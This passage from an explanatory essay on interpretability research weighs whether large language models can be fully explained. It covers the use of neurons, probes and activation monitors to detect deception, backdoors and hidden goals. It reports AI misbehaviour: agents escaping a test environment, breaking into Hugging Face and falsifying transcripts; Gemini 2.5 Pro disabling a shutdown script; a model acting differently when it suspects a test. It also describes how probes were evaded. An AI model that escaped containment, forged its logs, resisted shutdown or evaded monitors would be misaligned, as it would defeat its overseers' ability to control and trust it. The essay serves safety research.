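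This suggests a good reply to the third premise. If two explanations predict different results for some experiment, researchers can run it, because they have complete access to the network. If the explanations predict the same result for every possible experiment, it may not matter which one people use. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

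The reply is stronger in principle than in practice. A network with 30 parts has over a billion combinations of parts to remove. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, a typical token needs 205 subcomponents, which have about 5 × 10<sup>61</sup> combinations. Researchers can test only a few of these, and they have to choose without knowing which ones would distinguish the remaining explanations. If they choose badly, the surviving explanations can disagree on the inputs that matter, as with Drori's pronoun circuits that failed when both people had the same gender.

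Philosophers of interpretability disagree about whether a model has a single right explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* prefers to judge explanations by how well they help people predict and control a model, but points out that even someone who believes in a single true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others.

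### The case for trying

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Gao published his defence of that approach days later. He concedes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

Understanding a model's mechanisms can settle questions that its behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is scheming. Gao compares this to debugging software. A programmer can print a few values and try to guess the fault from them, or can inspect the running program with a debugger, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Knowing why a safety method works also makes it easier to predict whether it will keep working on future models, which will probably differ a lot from present ones.

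A commenter also argues that a fuller understanding of a model might be harder for the model to evade. If developers find a warning signal inside a model and train the model to stop producing it, the model may learn to hide the signal while keeping the behaviour. A fuller understanding could let them correct the cause instead.

Gao cites the circuits in weight-sparse models as evidence of progress. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new method because the weight-sparse models were built to be readable, as Gao acknowledges. He also says that neurons picked at random from these models are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits.

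According to Gao, every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He finds this encouraging because a field that has not exhausted its tests has clear room to improve. A sceptic could equally take it as a sign that partial successes do not add up to full understanding. Gao's proposal would help to decide between these views. He wants researchers to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use the patterns they find in it to make an interpretable GPT-2 easier to build. If each step does make the next one easier, the second premise is wrong.

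### What it would cost to describe every neuron

A rough estimate for Gemma 3 27B shows how much depends on automation. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that it has about 1.33 million neurons. If describing each one takes a researcher a day, and a researcher works 250 days a year, the job takes

1,330,000 / 250 ≈ 5,300 researcher-years

A thousand people could finish a complete account of the model in a little over five years, but the model would be obsolete by then. Describing positive and negative activations separately could double the work.

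AI agents could make this work much faster. If an agent needs an hour per neuron, 1,000 agents working continuously would finish in about eight weeks. The hour is an assumption, but agents already write neuron descriptions at Goodfire, and frontier models can now work directly with the weights of small networks. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write code to set all 5,994 weights of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without any training or automated search. Claude used hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning. This is only indirect evidence that agents could explain a large model, because choosing weights to carry out a known design is easier than working out the design behind trained weights.

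The harder question is how to check 1.33 million automated descriptions. Suppose that about 5% are wrong. To measure that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, people would have to check a random sample of

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 neurons

At a day each, that would take just over seven researcher-years, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. But the sample would show how many descriptions in the catalogue are wrong without identifying most of them, and about 67,000 wrong ones would remain. If 13 particular neurons carried out some dangerous behaviour, the sample would have about a 2% chance of including any of them.

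Agents could check every description instead, as the judge model does in Goodfire's tests, but their checks would be only as good as the test they use. An agent that writes descriptions and another that checks them may miss the same things, especially if they are copies of the same model and are given the same texts. Even Goodfire's simulation test replaces only one neuron at a time, whereas a complete account would have to pass a test that replaces all the neurons at once.

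The estimate also omits the attention heads and, above all, the interactions between neurons. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers with 21,504 neurons each, so the number of pairs in which one neuron can feed another in a later layer is

(62 × 61 / 2) × 21,504² ≈ 870 billion

Most of these connections probably do very little. In Turner and colleagues' one-layer model, 2.43% of the virtual weights supplied 90% of the benefit. If the same share applied here, about 21 billion connections would need explaining. At one minute each, this would take one agent 40,000 years, or a thousand agents 40 years. Explaining pairs would not be enough either, since Shone and Dunlap found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons.

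If many of the connections repeated the same few rules, nobody would work through such a list one item at a time. The work required for a complete account therefore depends mainly on how regular, and so how compressible, the connections are. No study of a large model has measured this regularity.

### Impossible, unaffordable or undefined

Some people who call a complete account of a large model impossible may mean that no person could hold one in mind, and they are almost certainly right about that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. By that standard, the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small is already too large. But this limit on human memory does not rule out an account that people consult with the help of software.

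Nobody has shown that such an account is impossible in principle. The weights are finite, anyone who has them can run any experiment on them, and most of the evidence for the second premise concerns methods that researchers are still replacing. With today's resources, describing every neuron looks feasible, but explaining all the important connections does not, unless they turn out to be very regular. Guaranteeing that nothing has been missed looks even less feasible, because checking combinations of parts gets exponentially harder as the number of parts grows.

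The remaining obstacle is that researchers have not agreed on what would count as a complete account. Gao admits there is no watertight definition of full understanding. By Nanda and colleagues' standard, researchers have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm of a model with about 226,000 weights, whereas the Alignment Research Center claims to fully understand only a model with 32 weights. Much of this 7,000-fold difference must come from the standards rather than the models.

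Even the basic concepts are unsettled. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) tried to explain how training selects some circuits over others, and found that the theory's predictions changed greatly with the exact definition of a circuit. The essay concludes that the field first needs a clearer idea of what kinds of things make up a network's computation, which more computing power would not provide.

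A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay describes a possible case where the definition of a complete account matters. Researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of the relevant inputs, even though no single explanation holds for all of them. Some people would call that a complete account of the model, and others would say that it only describes what the model does in one situation after another.

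## What can be done with a partial account

Researchers have already used incomplete knowledge of a model to change its behavior, as with the emoticon completions, and to find problems that ordinary tests had missed. How useful this knowledge is depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

A partial account of a model can support the claim that a mechanism is present, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that one is absent. For example, developers can show that a model has a mechanism for deceiving them by finding one and confirming its effect by experiment, without explaining the rest of the model. To show that it has none, they would have to rule out deception everywhere in the model and on every input it might receive.

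Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, drew this distinction in a 2025 forum post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Henry (2026) reports in *Whatever the Odds* that Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, "but failure to do so tells us little".

How little depends on how often the search succeeds. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a model has a hidden goal, and d the probability that the search finds such a goal if there is one. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

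P(hidden goal, given that nothing turned up) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal and a search detects 60% of such goals, an empty result lowers the chance to 4.3%. If the search detects only 20%, the chance falls to 8.2%. Researchers can measure the detection rate only on models in which they planted a goal themselves, and goals that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

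Claims that a model contains something can also be wrong. A feature for deception might be active because the input is a spy novel, so experimenting on a feature matters as much as finding it.

### If a tenth of the neurons were unread

Suppose researchers can read 90% of a model's neurons. That is more cautious than the audit by Cammarata, which left only 2% to 4% of neuron poles not understood. Suppose also that a harmful behaviour uses k neurons, which are a random sample of the model's neurons. The probability that the researchers can read none of them is

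P(all unread) = 0.1<sup>k</sup>

If a behaviour depends on six neurons, the probability of missing it is one in a million, because a single readable neuron is enough to reveal it. Explaining the behaviour in full is much harder, because all six neurons must be readable, and the probability of that is only 53%.

The unread neurons are unlikely to be a random sample, however. Many may be unread because they seldom activate, or because they activate only on texts missing from the researchers' collection, and a rare harmful behaviour would probably depend on such neurons. Suppose the first of the behaviour's six neurons has a 0.1 probability of being unread, and each further one has a 0.8 probability if those before it are unread. The probability that all six are unread is then 0.1 × 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 3.3%, about 33,000 times higher than if each were unread independently with a probability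 of 0.1.

Screening can make the sample even less random. If developers retrain a model whenever they find a harmful behaviour through a readable neuron, the harmful behaviours that remain are those they can't find this way, even if the model does nothing to hide them.

The reassuring figure also assumes that anyone who reads a neuron will recognize its part in the behaviour. Let r be the probability that they do. Then

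P(behaviour missed) = (1 − 0.9r)<sup>k</sup>

The table compares the three cases.

| Neurons used | Random sample, role always recognized | Unread neurons cluster | Random sample, role recognized 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.4% | 87% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 3.3% | 76% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.14% | 40% |

A low r is plausible because a harmful behaviour can consist of harmless parts. A model that leaks passwords might use one neuron for passwords, one for email addresses and one for requests to send something. All three have ordinary uses, and their descriptions would not suggest a leak. Descriptions can also omit a neuron's effect on the output, as with the neuron that promotes "John" in the study by Shone and Dunlap. Features with similar descriptions can play different roles, as with the look-alike features Anthropic tested.

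If r is this low, reading the remaining tenth of the neurons hardly helps. With six neurons and an r of 5%, it lowers the chance of missing the behaviour from 76% to 74%. Raising r to 50% while leaving that tenth unread lowers the chance to 2.8%. For this purpose, learning how neurons work together helps far more than describing more of them.

### Detecting, steering and auditing with neurons

Some safety tasks need only a few well-chosen neurons. Shone and Dunlap tested this on open-weight models in the second part of their November 2026 work. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what the neuron's output vector contributes.

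Neurons have been used to detect harmful text. They generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Unlike those classifiers, they need no labels, which could matter when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples of it.

Neurons can also steer a model, meaning that researchers add a vector to the residual stream to push its behaviour in some direction. A neuron already does this when it activates, so researchers can take its output vector w and add it themselves:

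h′ = h + αw

Here h is the residual stream and α sets the strength. This worked about as well as steering methods that require training.

The audit experiments used model organisms, models that researchers had deliberately given a known flaw. Some had backdoors, behaviours that a particular cue sets off. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs never mention the trait. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

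This kind of comparison makes the task much smaller, because the auditor has to explain only what changed. Shone and Dunlap also found that the additional training reused functions the neurons already had. If that holds for other models, descriptions written for one version could help people audit later ones. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Google DeepMind's team doesn't count model organisms among its most useful settings for open-ended research, because these models are artificial enough that a result may reflect a quirk of how they were made.

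The last experiment concerned unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Developers usually test it by checking whether the model starts failing questions on the subject, in this case cybersecurity. Shone and Dunlap looked inside public models that had gone through unlearning and concluded that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, although the usual test had suggested it was gone. In some cases, the mechanism resembled a backdoor. Finding no trace of the knowledge in the neurons would have been much weaker evidence that it was gone.

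### Investigating misbehaviour

The best-known use of internal evidence on a commercial model comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Henry (2026) describes them in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. The model never took the harmful action in 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test.

Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might carry this suspicion. One of the simplest was

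v = activation on "The following is a fictional scenario" − activation on "The following is a real scenario"

They steered the model away from such directions while it worked through the scenarios. It then mentioned tests less often. With some directions, it also took the harmful action up to 8% or 9% of the time, though the rate was 0% to 5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the change did not come just from disturbing the model. The highest figure is probably a little inflated because it is the worst result from several settings.

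People disagree about what the model had been doing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's team, describes it as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and points out that even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%. The experiment shows that awareness of a test lowered the rate of harmful actions, but it can't show why.

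None of this required knowing the model's circuits. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the field's long effort towards near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem, and that subtracting one pair of activations had worked. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the subtraction.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into sentences. It consists of two copies of a language model trained together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings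 with other methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it. They could succeed even when they had not seen the data that made the model misaligned.

This tool would score zero on a count of explained weights, because it describes what the model represents and not how the model computes it. The descriptions may also be wrong, since training rewards them for containing enough information to rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the tool can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. The descriptions therefore need independent confirmation, which a continuously running monitor can't provide for every alert.

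Some investigations need no evidence from inside the model. Google DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. When the researchers stated that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They needed only to read the model's reasoning and change the prompt to find a harmless explanation for what had looked like self-preservation.

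Written reasoning is a less reliable guide when the model has a reason to alter it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations, and by the time of the investigation the model was no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers.

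Henry takes the incident as an argument for monitoring activations, but it supports simpler precautions at least as strongly. OpenAI said its existing monitor of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not running.

### Several imperfect layers

Nanda thinks interpretability can still help against deception despite its limits. In the same 2025 post, as Henry quotes it, he calls it one layer of a defence in depth, which adds value as long as it provides some signal and makes different mistakes from the other layers.

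Adding a monitor that reads activations to one that reads transcripts helps only if it catches dangerous actions the transcript monitor misses. Suppose the transcript monitor misses 30% of dangerous actions and the activation monitor misses 60%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 18%. If the activation monitor catches nothing that the transcript monitor doesn't, together they still miss 30%. A second monitor can also add false alarms. Two monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions could flag almost 2% between them.

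There is some reason to expect different mistakes, because an agent that falsifies its transcript doesn't change its activations by doing so. But a model can influence its activations. Henry cites research by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced to zero the share of cases caught by a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. They needed access to the probe or control over the model's training to do this. A model in ordinary use would have neither, but developers who train a model against a probe could produce the same result by accident.

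Heimersheim thinks developers use probes too narrowly. They often use a probe as a first filter that takes little compute and decides which conversations a more compute-intensive monitor should check. He would use probes at any stage where they help.

Nanda doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the investment would be justified even if it helped only with the systems that come before superintelligence.

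### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025. It was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, its own and other people's, and its account of the decision lists several obstacles:

- Models seem to spread features across layers as well as within them.
- Models increasingly act through long chains of sampled text and tool use, which makes the algorithm to be explained much more complicated.
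- Autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away.
- Self-repair makes the results of ablation hard to interpret.
- Models built to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough at the frontier.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders in 2024 seems to have been a major influence. It spent months improving their reconstruction scores without learning whether the autoencoders were useful, because nobody knew what a given amount of error meant in practice. It learned more by trying them on specific tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

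The team therefore now starts from a practical goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and chooses a task on current models to measure progress towards it. It tries the simplest methods first. It also wants research to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives in two to five years.

It describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, which might succeed with more time and investment, and has not called for others to stop. It asks that people judge the effort by what it achieves on practical tasks, not by reconstruction error. Nanda sounded more pessimistic in a 2025 interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Wiblin, the interviewer, reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of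 what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey puts more weight on urgency than Google DeepMind's team, which stressed disappointing progress. Developers have relied on reading what models write, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI)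 also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is also continuing basic research at other levels of description into how models think and generalize.

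Critics think the two laboratories may be giving up too early. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement argues that insisting on a clear path to impact within ten years would have ruled out Newton's and Darwin's theories, because nobody could have said in advance what they would be good for. Others replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements, and that these can substantially reduce the risk from AI without a deep theory of intelligence. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers pursue both understanding and practical scores, they end up favoring the scores, because they keep a method only if it beats simpler ones.

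Heimersheim questions the argument from short timelines. If AI systems soon automate research, they could do decades' worth of it in months or years, which might be enough to finish the slow, fundamental work that people now set aside. That would help only if the automated research arrived before the systems that most need explaining, and if people could check it.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Researchers test explanations mainly on the inputs they have, which is a weakness of both the practical successes and most measures of coverage. testingthewaters raised this objection in response to the neuron descriptions by Tigges and colleagues. The objection starts from the reasons Elhage and colleagues gave in 2021 for studying circuits. They worried that large models behave in unexpected and sometimes harmful ways in new situations, and hoped that understanding a model's mechanisms would let people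 anticipate this. An explanation that predicts a model well only on familiar text doesn't serve that purpose, because people could have learned as much by watching the model.

Average scores hide failures on rare passages. If attempts to bypass a model's safeguards make up one passage in 10,000, an explanation that fails on every one of them loses only a hundredth of a percentage point from its average score. A random sample of 1,000 passages has about a 10% chance of including at least one such attempt.

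Henry mentions one such failure from a 2021 study. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to encode one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared on a different collection of text. In another case, Google DeepMind's team expected classifiers built from a few interpretable autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, but they mostly did not. The error nodes in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for a scrambled malware request are a third example.

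Testing explanations on the stranger kinds of text that testingthewaters lists would show whether they still hold when a model has to work out a new rule on the spot. But developers can't test every situation in advance.

Because a model's weights stay the same whatever the input, an explanation of how they work can help researchers predict what the model will do with inputs nobody has tried. Such predictions held for induction heads on random tokens and for bracket counting on long lists. Both cases involve simple mechanisms in small models, but descriptions of activations have mostly not yet been shown to support such predictions. Predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs is therefore the best practical reason to keep trying to explain more of the weights.
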